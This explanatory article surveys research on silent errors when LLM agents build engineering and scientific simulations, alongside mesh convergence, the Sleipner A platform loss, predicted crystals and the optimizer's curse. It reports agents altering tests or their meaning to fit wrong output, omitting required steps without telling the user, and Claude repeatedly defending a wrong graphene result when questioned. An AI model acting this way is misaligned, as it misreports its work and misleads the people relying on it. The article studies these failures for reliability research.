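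Park and colleagues also ran a complete calculation, from the user's request to a reported diffusion rate, 30 times. They found no errors in 22 runs, benign errors in 4, silent errors in 4 and loud errors in none. These runs divided the work among several agents. A single agent with the same tools and instructions made silent errors in 12 of 30 runs.

In one of these cases, the agent was told to extend the simulation if a straight line fitted the data poorly. In three runs it skipped the extension but warned the user that the fit was inadequate, which the researchers rated as benign. In another run it skipped the extension without warning the user, so the error was silent. The tests mostly used GPT-5 and a smaller version of it, which newer models have since overtaken, and the complete runs covered only one type of calculation.

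### Reading the equation from the file

Since a silent error leaves no sign in the output, somebody has to inspect the input. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, automated that inspection for MOOSE, an open-source simulator for problems that combine, for example, heat, fluid flow and deformation. MOOSE suits this because its input files name each term of the equation separately. The temperature T of a heated solid, for instance, follows

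ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) − q = 0

The first term is the heat the material stores as it warms, which depends on its density ρ and specific heat c. The second term is heat conduction, which depends on the conductivity k, and q is the heat supplied. A MOOSE file has a separate entry for each term. A file that lists conduction and supplied heat but not storage describes the final, steady temperature instead of the warming.

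The group's checker reads a file's terms and their coefficients, the boundary conditions and the starting values. It rebuilds the equation from these and compares it item by item with an expert's version, marking each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It does this without running a solver or using an LLM. To test the checker, the researchers altered 220 expert files. Its verdict stayed the same after all 962 changes that did not affect the physics, such as renaming a variable. It flagged 1,286 of the 1,313 changes that altered the physics and did not accept any of the other 27.

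In May 2026 the group had three LLMs write a MOOSE file for each of 220 problem descriptions, in one attempt without feedback. In November it tested newer models, which first wrote down how they interpreted the request. The table shows the May results and two of the November ones.

| LLM | Files that ran (of 220) | Ran but encoded a different problem | Ran and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
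| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (May) | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 (May) | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (May) | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol (November) | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (November) | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The checker found no violation in the remaining files that ran, but it could not resolve every item. So in the May test, 41 to 60% of the files that ran encoded a different problem from the expert's. A file counted as running if it passed a short start-up test, but the share was similar, 39 to 56%, among files that ran to completion. Of the 180 faulty files from May, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition.

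These differences usually changed the answer. The researchers solved a subset of 98 problems and compared the results with those from the expert files. Of the 63 comparable results from faulty files, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was nearly twice the correct value. Of the 48 results from files that had passed every check, 6 were off by more than 1%.

The percentages are for an LLM writing a file in one attempt, with the GPT models' reasoning set to "none". An agent that reads the manual and revises its work would probably do better. The expert files had errors too, and Song and colleagues had to correct 38 terms in 34 of them. The checker is also literal, so it flags, for example, a correct file that uses a different system of units.

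An obvious next step is to show the LLM the checker's report and let it repair the file. In real use, the checker has no expert version to compare the file with, so it has to use the LLM's own written interpretation of the request. The researchers compared repair using this report with asking the LLM to review its work without it. Of seven models, two did better with the report, three did clearly worse, and two showed differences too small to be sure of.

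The checker's report was harmful when the input file was right but the LLM had misread the request. Suppose an LLM records the bracket's load as 500 N but puts the correct 2,224 N in the input file. The checker would list 2,224 N as a violation, and the LLM would change it to 500 N. With GPT-5.4 mini, the report led to a worse file in 35 cases, 28 of which followed this pattern. The edited files were also slightly more likely to run, so a test that only checked for crashes would have counted the edits as improvements.

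The researchers then corrected the misreadings a third at a time for the three models that had done worse. The report became more useful at each step, and it outperformed the self-review for all three models once all the correctable errors were fixed.

### Thirty silent errors in simulated factories

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) studies simulations of how parts flow through a factory, not of stresses or temperatures. Parts arrive, wait in queues, occupy machines and workers, and leave, and the program jumps from one event to the next. Engineers use these models to decide how many machines, workers and storage places a plant needs.

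The two researchers built SimuLean, a simulator for AI agents to operate, and wrote 18 modelling tasks, ranging from a single machine to published production lines. Two LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made 243 attempts. A separate program then ran each finished model 100 times and compared it with a reference model the researchers had written. A model was valid if its throughput and the share of time its machines and workers were busy came within 5% of the reference, and its queues and waiting times within 15%. The study took no measurements in a factory, so "valid" means only that a model agreed with the reference model.

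The agents produced 207 valid models and ran out of their text allowance in 6 attempts. The other 30 attempts ended in silent errors, none of which SimuLean's gate caught. The gate builds each model and runs it briefly to check for error messages, stalls and deadlocks.

Fifteen of the 30 were the same mistake on one task. The agents stopped two workstations for the operator's break but did not stop the operator, so an operator with a half-finished part counted as working through the break. The model showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%, although the line's output was correct.

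Nine came from a task that said "demand has doubled". The starting model already included the doubled demand, and the agents doubled it again in all nine attempts. For example, if the plant had originally received 10 orders an hour, the starting model would have used 20 and the agents would have simulated 40. The wording is ambiguous, and a human modeller could have made the same mistake or asked what it meant. None of the agents asked, but nobody was there to answer, and they did report their assumptions.

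Three errors involved the unit of time. In two of them, the agents read the task's minutes as hours, so a three-minute operation took three hours in the model and the line's throughput came out 60 times too low. The agents still found the best way to divide storage space between the machines, which was their goal, because slowing everything down by the same factor does not change which layout is best. An engineer could have used the model to choose a layout, but not to promise delivery dates. In two of the last three errors, agents added a priority rule that the task did not contain. In the third, they modelled a forklift's work differently from the description.

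After seeing these failures, the researchers wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One looks for workers who are busy while their station is stopped. Another uses Little's law, a theorem about queues:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is the average time they spend in it. Together, the eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. Fifteen of the 16 involved the operator's break. The researchers already knew about that error when they wrote the checks, so the checks would probably catch a smaller share of new errors. The remaining error was a wrong time unit, which the Little's law check flagged for an unrelated reason.

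A check against Little's law cannot reveal a wrong unit, because reading minutes as hours divides λ by 60 and multiplies W by 60, which leaves their product, L, unchanged. The law also holds at any demand the plant can handle, including one that an agent has doubled by mistake.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also planted 45 defects in correct models, such as wrong routes, units or capacities, to see what each method would catch.

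| Method | Silent errors flagged (of 30) | Planted defects caught (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Build-and-run gate | 0 | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 11 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 30 | 32 |

The 30 in the last row is true by definition, because the researchers used the reference comparison to identify the silent errors. The gate caught four, all of them missing connections that stopped a production line. Even the reference comparison missed 13 planted defects, presumably because they changed the compared results too little.

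### The crane in the wrong place

In the same study, the agents' models led the researchers to an error in a published model built by experts. The published model, which Pernas-Álvarez helped create, simulates a workshop where a robot welds steel joints for offshore wind turbine foundations. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a specification of about 2,400 words and had it model the workshop several times, both in SimuLean and in ordinary Python code.

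In the published model, each foundation took 4.84 working days. In the three Python models, it took between 5.11 and 5.14 days, about 6% longer. A mistake by one agent was unlikely to have produced the same gap three times, so the researchers checked the published model stage by stage. They found that one assembly step occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building. Correcting this raised the published model's time to 4.98 days. The agent then built nine more models from a corrected specification, and their times differed from the corrected model's by at most 0.4%.

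The discovery was partly luck. The researchers had written the first specification from the published model, so it contained the same mistake about the crane, and the agents had built that mistake into their models. If the totals had matched anyway, nobody would have investigated. Some of the SimuLean models came close to the published figure, but the closest included models whose agents had reported simplifying some of the rules. Anyone who judged the models by how closely they matched the published figure would have picked those.

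People also enter wrong values. To compare speeds, each of the researchers built two of the simpler benchmark models by hand, which took 12 to 14.5 minutes per model. In both models, one of them typed an average time into a field meant for a rate and had to correct it.

### Wrong results with good explanations

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a simulation project whose operator, unlike the factory researchers, did not know what the right answers looked like. The operator, a researcher with a degree in electrical engineering, had never used MOOSE or studied fluid mechanics. They worked with GPT and Claude models to simulate how graphene grows on copper in a tube furnace. Methane gas flows through the furnace and leaves carbon on the hot metal.

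The researchers use "false summit" to mean a simulation that converges and looks right to someone who doesn't know enough to see that the physics is wrong. In the furnace, the gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvin and its density falls to about a quarter of its initial value. Both GPT and Claude first chose a transport equation that leaves out this change. The simulated methane then thinned out around the copper, as if a real reaction were using it up. In another version of the error, it fell to about 27% of its inlet level across much of the furnace. Switching off the reaction exposes the fault, because the methane level should then hardly change along the furnace. After the researchers corrected the equation, the level varied by less than 0.01% in this test.

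The term "silent drift" describes a wrong value that enters early and stays. GPT wrongly set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 metres per second. The operator's check at that stage covered the flow pattern but not the speed, and the error remained through 13 more prompts.

A short hand calculation gives the right speed. The gas supply is 100.5 cm³ per minute, measured at atmospheric pressure and 273 kelvin. The furnace runs at about 1/950 of atmospheric pressure, and the gas enters at 300 kelvin, so it expands to 100.5 × 950 × 300/273, or about 105,000 cm³ per minute. That is 1,750 cm³ per second through a tube with a cross-section of 5.07 cm², which gives 3.45 metres per second. The speed in the model was more than four times as high.

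In the most troubling episode, Claude defended a wrong result. Its model showed graphene covering 98.5% of the copper after half a second, roughly 200 times too fast by Chiang and He's estimate, mainly because the formula for gas density was upside down. When the operator questioned the result, Claude justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas moves. Challenged again, Claude gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and after a third challenge it gave a different argument for the same conclusion. The model's coverage still stayed between 0 and 100%, as it should, and its mass balance was almost perfect. The researchers found the faults by comparing the code term by term with published rate equations.

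Chiang and He report on one novice and one process, with models from the first half of 2026, and the novice classified the failures. Their report can show that such failures happen, but not how often. With explicit instructions drawn from the literature, the hardest stage took GPT 2 prompts instead of 23 and Claude 4 instead of 11. Even with those instructions, Claude defended the wrong coverage.

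### Tests that share the code's mistake

Agents can also write tests for their own work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) examined how well this works for finite-element analysis, which divides a part into small elements and was also the method used in the stent study. The agents wrote the simulation code itself rather than an input file. Six LLMs worked on 17 tasks in two agent set-ups, running and revising their code before submitting it. Of the 926 programs submitted, 249 were wrong.

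The researchers used a panel of LLM judges to work out why these 249 programs had passed the agents' own checks. A program's testing could have several faults.

| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Tested too few situations | 73.1% |
| Relied on generic consistency checks | 70.3% |
| Tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% |
| Changed the test, or its meaning, to fit the wrong output | 12.0% |
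| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% |
| Set tolerances too loose to catch an error | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh. GLM-5.2 confirmed that its equations had the right symmetry and treated this as proof that the whole formulation was correct. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected answer, so its tests passed. An agent could do the same with the bracket by entering 500 N in both the simulation and the hand formula, which would then agree on 208 MPa. The percentages are approximate because the three initial judges all agreed on only 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth LLM decided the rest.

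An LLM that writes good code does not necessarily write good tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs in 87.1% of single attempts, the best result of 15 models. But only 49.9% of its tests both accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Hamdi and colleagues then had one LLM write the program and another write tests from the task description, without seeing the program's source code or the first LLM's reasoning. With Astra writing code and Fable testing, 79 of 85 programs were correct. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct. Astra had solved 70 in single attempts without a tester. The researchers did not compare this setup with one agent using the same amount of computing, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing. Both LLMs worked from the same task description, so an error in it would have misled them both.

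### Consistent with itself or with the request

During development of their GEOS system, Taverniers and colleagues asked it to simulate injecting 2 kg of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring the site without injection until day 3,650. The system produced input decks that specified 10 or 5 kg per second and did not stop injection on time. These runs still passed the software's check because the mass of CO₂ injected matched the increase in the mass stored underground. A deck that injected 10 kg per second until day 3,650 would store about 3.2 million tonnes instead of the 250,000 tonnes requested.

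The mass balance checks internal consistency by comparing one part of a simulation with another. Little's law, the symmetry of the equations in a finite-element program and the rule that coverage must stay between 0 and 100% do the same. These checks can reveal a simulation that contradicts itself, such as one in which an operator works at a stopped station, but not one that correctly solves the wrong problem. The software can find the wrong injection rate only by using a figure from outside the simulation, the 2 kg per second in the request. The researchers added code that compares the rate and stopping time in the deck with the request, and the stored CO₂ with the amount that the request implies. Five new runs passed both these checks and the physical ones.

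A wrong value can look reasonable until somebody compares it with the specification. In another test, the researchers gave the sealing rock above the storage layer the same permeability as the storage rock, so it no longer acted as a seal. The simulation ran and passed its physical checks. Rock with that permeability exists, and the value was wrong only for that layer.

A check against a specification is only reliable if the specification is correct. In the GEOS system, an LLM extracts the requested figures, so a misreading could end up in both the deck and the figures that the software compares it with. This happened in the MOOSE experiments when LLMs "repaired" correct files to match their own misreadings. As with the bracket, only a comparison with the original request would reveal such an error.

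## Numerical error and missing physics

Even if the LLM records the bracket's load correctly and the specification contains every limit that matters, the simulator can still give the wrong stress. The solver may approximate the equations too coarsely, or the equations may leave out the effect that breaks the part.

Rerunning a deterministic simulation does not reduce such an error, because it gives the same wrong number each time. Repetition can help with an unsteady scale, where averaging several readings gets closer to a part's true weight.

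### Three meshes and one limit

Dividing a continuous part into elements introduces discretisation error, which normally shrinks as the elements get smaller. Engineers estimate it by repeating the simulation on finer meshes. Suppose a part's stress limit is 110 MPa and an engineer halves the element size twice.

| Element size | Peak stress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 100 MPa | Pass |
| 2 mm | 108 MPa | Pass |
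| 1 mm | 112 MPa | Fail |

A pipeline that used either of the coarser meshes would accept this part.

The three results also show roughly where the stress is heading. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a guide to checking flow simulations that NASA hosts, takes the error to be proportional to h^p, where h is the element size and p is the order of convergence. With each halving, the change in the result then shrinks by a factor of 2^p. Here the stress rose by 8 MPa and then by 4, so

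p = ln(8 / 4) / ln 2 = 1

If this continues, further halvings will add 2 MPa, then 1, then 0.5 and so on, or another 4 MPa in total. The guide's formula gives the same answer:

Extrapolated stress = 112 + (112 − 108) / (2¹ − 1) = 116 MPa

The grid convergence index (GCI) turns the last change into an error band, using a safety factor of 1.25 if there are at least three meshes:

GCI = 1.25 × (4 / 112) / (2¹ − 1) = 4.5%

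That is 5 MPa either side of 112 MPa. The low end, 107 MPa, is below the limit, but the stress has risen with every refinement, so the engineer should expect a value nearer 116 MPa and reject the part.

With only the two coarser runs, the engineer would have had to assume a value for p, and the guide recommends a safety factor of 3 in that case. For p = 2, a common value, the index is 7.4%, or 8 MPa either side of 108 MPa, so the band extends to 116 MPa. A second mesh would have been enough to cast doubt on the pass, because it allows an estimate of the error that the 100 MPa result alone does not.

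The guide also gives a test of whether the meshes are fine enough for this arithmetic. The index for the coarser pair of meshes, divided by 2^p times the index for the finer pair, should be about 1. Here it is 1.04. But if p comes from the same three runs, this ratio always equals the finest result divided by the middle one, 112/108, so it is near 1 whenever those two results are close. Comparing p with the method's theoretical order is more informative. The Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* treats agreement between the two as a good sign.

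Refining the mesh does not always make the result converge. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the equations for an elastic solid give an infinite stress, so the calculated peak keeps growing as the elements shrink. At a right-angled corner, it grows by about 37% each time the element size is halved, for example from 100 MPa to 137 MPa and then 188 MPa. Real corners are slightly rounded, and an engineer has to model the rounding to get a meaningful peak. A pipeline that ran only the first mesh would report 100 MPa and could not detect this growth.

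Finer meshes require much more computation. Halving the element size in three dimensions gives eight times as many elements, and a simulation that advances through time usually needs time steps half as long. Lockard (2010), a NASA researcher, therefore estimates that the work increases by a factor of 16. At that rate, a two-hour stent simulation would take 32 hours on the next mesh and about three weeks on the one after that. Lockard notes that most flow simulations already use nearly the finest mesh that is practical to run. A pipeline that tests hundreds of candidates can hardly refine the mesh for all of them, but it could for the finalists.

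Many solvers also approach the answer through repeated corrections and stop when the corrections become small, but the remaining error can still be large. If each correction is 99% as large as the one before, a solver that stops after a correction of 0.1 MPa leaves out about 10 MPa of further corrections. The journal warns that a common stopping rule, a thousandfold drop in the imbalance left in the equations, is not always strict enough. It recommends keeping the error from stopping early at least ten times smaller than the discretisation error.

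Software can run such tests automatically. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a pipeline in which an LLM writes the solver and a "judge" checks whether the problem has a stable solution, whether the method converges and how large the error could be. On 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists, the pipeline succeeded 89% of the time with the judge and 53% without it. Yang also reports that the judge cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% over 134 cases, but elsewhere the paper gives the 42% for only the 12 problems Yang used to design the checks. The error bounds hold only if the LLM wrote the specification correctly. Yang works for the company behind the system.

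### The loss of Sleipner A

A poor mesh contributed to the loss of a Norwegian gas platform in 1991. Sleipner A was to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high, made up of 24 large cells with 32 small triangular shafts, or tricells, between them. The tricells were open to the sea at the top. On 23 August the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a tricell wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes, after all 22 people on board had got off. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, put the total loss at about US$700 million.

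Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, announced its findings that October. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. Where it failed, the calculated shear forces, which slide one slice of wall past the next, were 53% of the correct values. SINTEF, the research institute that advised the investigation, gives the same error as a 47% underestimate.

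Wackers, who interviewed several of the engineers, describes in *Resonating Cultures* (2004) how the mesh got worse. After thinning the walls to save weight, the designers found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They shortened the walls by filling in the corners with concrete, which reduced the number of elements in each modelled wall from six to four. Some of those elements were skewed.

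The design had other problems besides the mesh. The wall broke under about 65 metres of water, although the intended safety factor required it to withstand 105. The building-code formula predicted that the wall would fail at 120 metres, because the formula overestimated how much compression along the wall would strengthen it. Some of the steel bars in the corners were also too short. Collins and colleagues calculated that bars half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water, still well short of 105. Statoil concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a sound design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

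Reviewers missed the error partly because they relied on the same software to select which places to check. It tested several thousand places under several hundred load combinations and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. The calculated force at the ends of the tricell walls was too low and the calculated strength too high, so those places were not listed. Statoil also found that engineers had rarely evaluated the results independently.

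An outside firm, Veritec, expressed concern about irregular elements. The design team had consultants review them, corrected some and left the ones in the tricells unchanged. The angles of those in the tricells were 13 and 26 degrees off square, and the team's software handbook reported good results up to 45 degrees. The designers of an earlier platform had used similar elements.

Wackers argues that nobody made an error by the standards of the time, and that the mistakes became obvious only afterwards. Collins and colleagues are less forgiving and say that engineers can always find most of the important quantities with fairly simple hand calculations. For this wall, the calculation is short. When water presses evenly on a wall between two supports, each end carries half of the total force, so a computed force of about half that at each end should have stood out. But somebody would first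 have had to choose this wall to check from several thousand places. Engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from before computers, and builders had finished most of it by the time the new computer results arrived.

### What the equations leave out

The grid convergence index estimates how far a simulation result is from the one an infinitely fine mesh would give. Even the result from an infinitely fine mesh can differ from how the real part behaves. Engineers can trust a model only within its domain of validity, the range of conditions where measurements have shown it to be accurate enough for the purpose.

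The bracket could easily be used outside that range. The handbook yield strength of 276 MPa is for room temperature. At about 200 °C the alloy yields at roughly 100 MPa, so a bracket next to a hot exhaust would bend permanently under its calculated stress of 208 MPa.

The simulation model also holds the bar in a perfectly rigid wall. If the real mounting lets the bar tilt by one degree, the tip drops 3.5 mm on top of the 6.7 mm from bending. The bending stress stays the same because neither the load nor its distance from the wall has changed.

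Ignoring the coupling between heat and stress is harmless as long as the bar can expand freely. If rigid supports hold both ends and the bar warms by 50 °C, the blocked expansion alone causes a stress of about 80 MPa.

Manufactured dimensions also vary. If the workshop makes the bar 11.5 mm deep instead of 12, the stress rises to 227 MPa and the bracket still passes. But an optimiser set to minimise metal might choose a depth of 10.5 mm, which gives 272 MPa and only just passes. The same half-millimetre shortfall would then raise the stress to 300 MPa. Optimisation tends to use up such margins, even when the design does not exploit a numerical flaw.

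The part may also fail in a way that nobody modelled. If the same bar is used as an upright post one metre tall, free to pivot at both ends, it will buckle under about 1,960 N, when the compressive stress is only 8 MPa. A simulation that only compares stress with yield strength would pass the post with a safety factor of more than 30.

### When missing physics changes the decision

The tilting mount matters for a camera but doesn't affect the bracket's strength. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, whose factory simulations produced the 30 silent errors, also tested how much physical detail a simulation needs to support a decision. In their model, automated vehicles carry parts between three machines. They wanted to find the smallest fleet that could deliver at least 38 parts an hour while keeping the average time a part spends in the system to at most 720 seconds.

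The study modelled the vehicles' travel in four ways. The simplest model gave each trip a fixed time. Two others used distance, one along the aisles and the other across a grid. The most detailed used a game engine to simulate every vehicle's movement, including collisions and congestion. In wide aisles, the detailed model's flow times were within about 2% of the grid model's, and every model that took account of the layout led to a fleet of three vehicles.

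In narrow, single-lane aisles, the vehicles got in each other's way. With two vehicles, the mean flow time was 983 seconds in the detailed model, 878 in the aisle model, 863 in the grid model and 787 with fixed times. The simpler models underestimated the detailed model's time by 11 to 20%, but two vehicles missed the 720-second target in all four models. Only the fixed-time model led to a different fleet, and that was because of the parts-per-hour target.

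With a limit of 900 seconds, two vehicles would have met the flow-time target in all three simpler models and failed it in the detailed one. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira chose this limit after seeing the results, to illustrate the point. The detailed model's 983 seconds is an average of only five runs, which ranged from 638 to 1,248 seconds. It could easily be off by 100 seconds, which is about the gap between that model and the aisle model. Nobody compared any of the models with real vehicles.

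The same reasoning applies to error from the mesh. An error of 4 MPa can change whether a design passes when the calculated stress is 112 MPa and the limit is 110 MPa, but not when the limit is 150 MPa.

### Predicted crystals

AI systems have proposed huge numbers of new materials, and chemists have tried to make some of them. Researchers usually check the proposals by simulation with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the energy of the electrons in a crystal. Software compares the energy of the proposed compound with that of every known combination of other substances with the same overall composition. The lowest of these energies form a boundary called the convex hull. If the compound's energy is below this hull, breaking down into the other substances would not lower it, and databases list the compound as stable.

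Suppose a compound's calculated energy is 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of its best competitor. If somebody then adds a competitor that is 20 meV lower, the compound becomes unstable, although its own calculated energy has not changed.

The comparison also applies only to perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. Heat favours disorder, in which different elements occupy the same type of site at random. If half of a compound's atoms are on sites that two elements share equally, disorder lowers its free energy by about 38 meV per atom at 1,000 °C, and many predicted compounds are stable by a smaller margin. The calculation leaves out how quickly the compound forms, whether any practical recipe produces it and whether it would be useful.

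*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google DeepMind's GNoME system had found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known ones. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined these claims and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that this criticism was of the predictions, not of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California often discussed alongside GNoME.

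A-Lab's team reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 attempted new compounds in 17 days. Critics concluded that none were new, as Chemistry World reported. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), the critics judged about two thirds of the compounds to be probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ones. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. He also conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a human could analyse the X-ray data better.

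In a 2026 correction, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and rechecked the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the count is now 36 of 57. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that this count includes partly disordered versions of the targets. The robots did make many of the target compounds, at least by this looser standard, but the team no longer claims that the compounds were new to science.

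Di Gianluca's group tested 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and identified the products with X-rays.

| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted structure formed | 6 |
| Another ordered structure formed | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure formed | 10 |
| Other disordered mixture formed | 1 |
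| Ingredients separated into several substances | 11 |
| Products not identified | 4 |

Chemists had already reported three of the eight ordered compounds. By the strictest count, the test produced three new materials. X-rays could not distinguish order from disorder in three of the ten disordered cases, so the predictions may have been slightly more accurate than the table suggests. Arc melting is also only one way to make a compound, and one that fails to form this way might form by another method.

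Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

The choice of targets makes a large difference to how many predicted compounds researchers can make. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. In their own test, 11 of the 34 compounds had a low predicted risk of disorder, lay below the hull in one database and could withstand small vibrations. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But they derived these three criteria from the same 34 results, so the criteria still need to be tested on new compounds.

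### When a learned model replaces the solver

A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a simulator. GNoME's neural networks are surrogates for DFT, which Merchant's team used to check the networks' proposals. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira made a simpler surrogate by fitting the aisle model's travel times to runs of the detailed model. It gave a flow time of 986 seconds, close to the detailed model's 983, and needed about a millisecond of computing per simulated hour instead of 190 seconds. The match shows only that the fit worked, because the surrogate was fitted to the same runs it was compared with.

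An engineer using a solver can shrink the mesh elements until the result stops changing significantly. A surrogate model has no equivalent setting that removes its error, which depends largely on how closely a new design resembles those in the training data.

Suppose somebody trains a surrogate for the bracket by fitting a quadratic curve to the stresses for bars 12, 14 and 16 mm deep. For a 13 mm bar, the curve is off by only 0.4%. At 8 mm, well outside the training range, it gives 377 MPa where the formula gives 469 MPa, an underestimate of 20%. Even slightly outside the range, the error can make a failing design pass. For a 10.3 mm bar, the surrogate gives 271 MPa, which is under the 276 MPa limit, but the correct stress is 283 MPa.

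Merchant and colleagues report that GNoME's models work on crystals unlike those in their training data, including ones with more than four elements. If so, larger training sets can reduce errors on such crystals. But DFT leaves out temperature and disorder in these stability checks, so even a perfect surrogate for DFT would leave them out too.

The synthesis test gives a little evidence of how useful a surrogate is as a checker. Di Gianluca and colleagues used MatterSim, a learned model of the forces between atoms, to calculate whether small vibrations would make each crystal collapse into another structure. For eight of the 34 compounds, every structure that the databases listed as stable failed this check, and none of the eight compounds formed. Of the other 26, eight formed. Failing the check was therefore stronger evidence that a compound would not form than passing it was that a compound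 would. But the sample is small, and if eight of the 34 compounds were picked at random, there would be about a 9% chance that none of them had formed.

A common compromise is to screen candidates with a surrogate and run the full solver on the finalists. This would catch the 10.3 mm bar, because the solver would calculate 283 MPa. A good design that the surrogate had wrongly rejected would still be lost, because it would never reach the solver.

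## How searching for the best score favours simulator errors

Running the full solver on the finalists removes a surrogate's errors, but the solver has its own errors, and a search makes them matter more. Suppose a simulator overrates some designs, underrates others and is right on average. An engineer who simulates a single design has no particular reason to expect it to perform worse than its score, but one who simulates 1,000 and builds the highest-scoring design should expect it to fall short, because an overrated design is more likely to come first than an underrated one.

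### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about business decisions, such as how to develop an oil field, and showed that the effect arises even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

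Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner is the design with the highest score, and the best design is the one with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best design's, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's gap, its score minus its true value, is at least as large as the best design's gap. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best design's gap is zero on average, so the winner's average gap is zero or more.

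The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, since the best option then usually wins. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave this figure as 0.22 because their simulation model contained an error, which they corrected in 2007. The wrong figures had looked plausible, falling steadily as the options moved apart, and only an outside reader noticed them.

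For a design search, it is more realistic to let the true values vary as well:

Score = true value + error

If both parts are normal and independent, the simulator overrates the winner on average by

(σ_E² / σ_S) × m_N

Here σ_E is the standard deviation of the errors, σ_S is the standard deviation of the scores, and m_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

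Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for the true values and 5 for the errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.18. For 100 candidates, m_N is about 2.508, so the winner scores 11.18 × 2.508 = 28.0 points above the average design. The errors account for 25/125, or a fifth, of the variance in the scores and, on average, a fifth of the winner's lead, so the winner's true value is only 22.4 points above average.

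| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 36.2 | 29.0 | 7.2 |

Searching is still worthwhile here. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises the winner's true value by 6.6 points, and even a perfect simulator would only bring it to 32.4. The score becomes misleading when someone compares it with a limit. If the specification requires 30 points, the winner of 1,000 appears to pass by 6 points, but a design with a score of 36.2 has only about a 41% chance of truly reaching 30.

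Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each score with what one would have expected of such a design beforehand. In this example, that means multiplying every lead over the average by 0.8. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged if the simulator is equally reliable for all designs. If its errors have a standard deviation of 10 for unusual shapes, the engineer should halve the leads of those designs instead. An unusual design that scores 34 then drops to 17, behind a familiar one that scores 30 and drops to 24. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to know these probabilities. For a type of part that nobody has built, there are no measurements to estimate them from.

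The curse comes only from errors that differ between designs. If an LLM misreads the bracket's load, every candidate gets the same false advantage, so the ranking is still right although all the stresses are wrong. Errors that depend on a design's shape do affect the ranking. In the stent study, the noise from rebuilding the mesh was far too small to explain the best design's improvement. Leaving crimping out of the optimisation is a more likely source of favourable error, since one design lost nearly half of its advantage in the reference model, which included crimping. The curse would cause a drop like this, but one design is not enough to tell how much of the drop came from selection.

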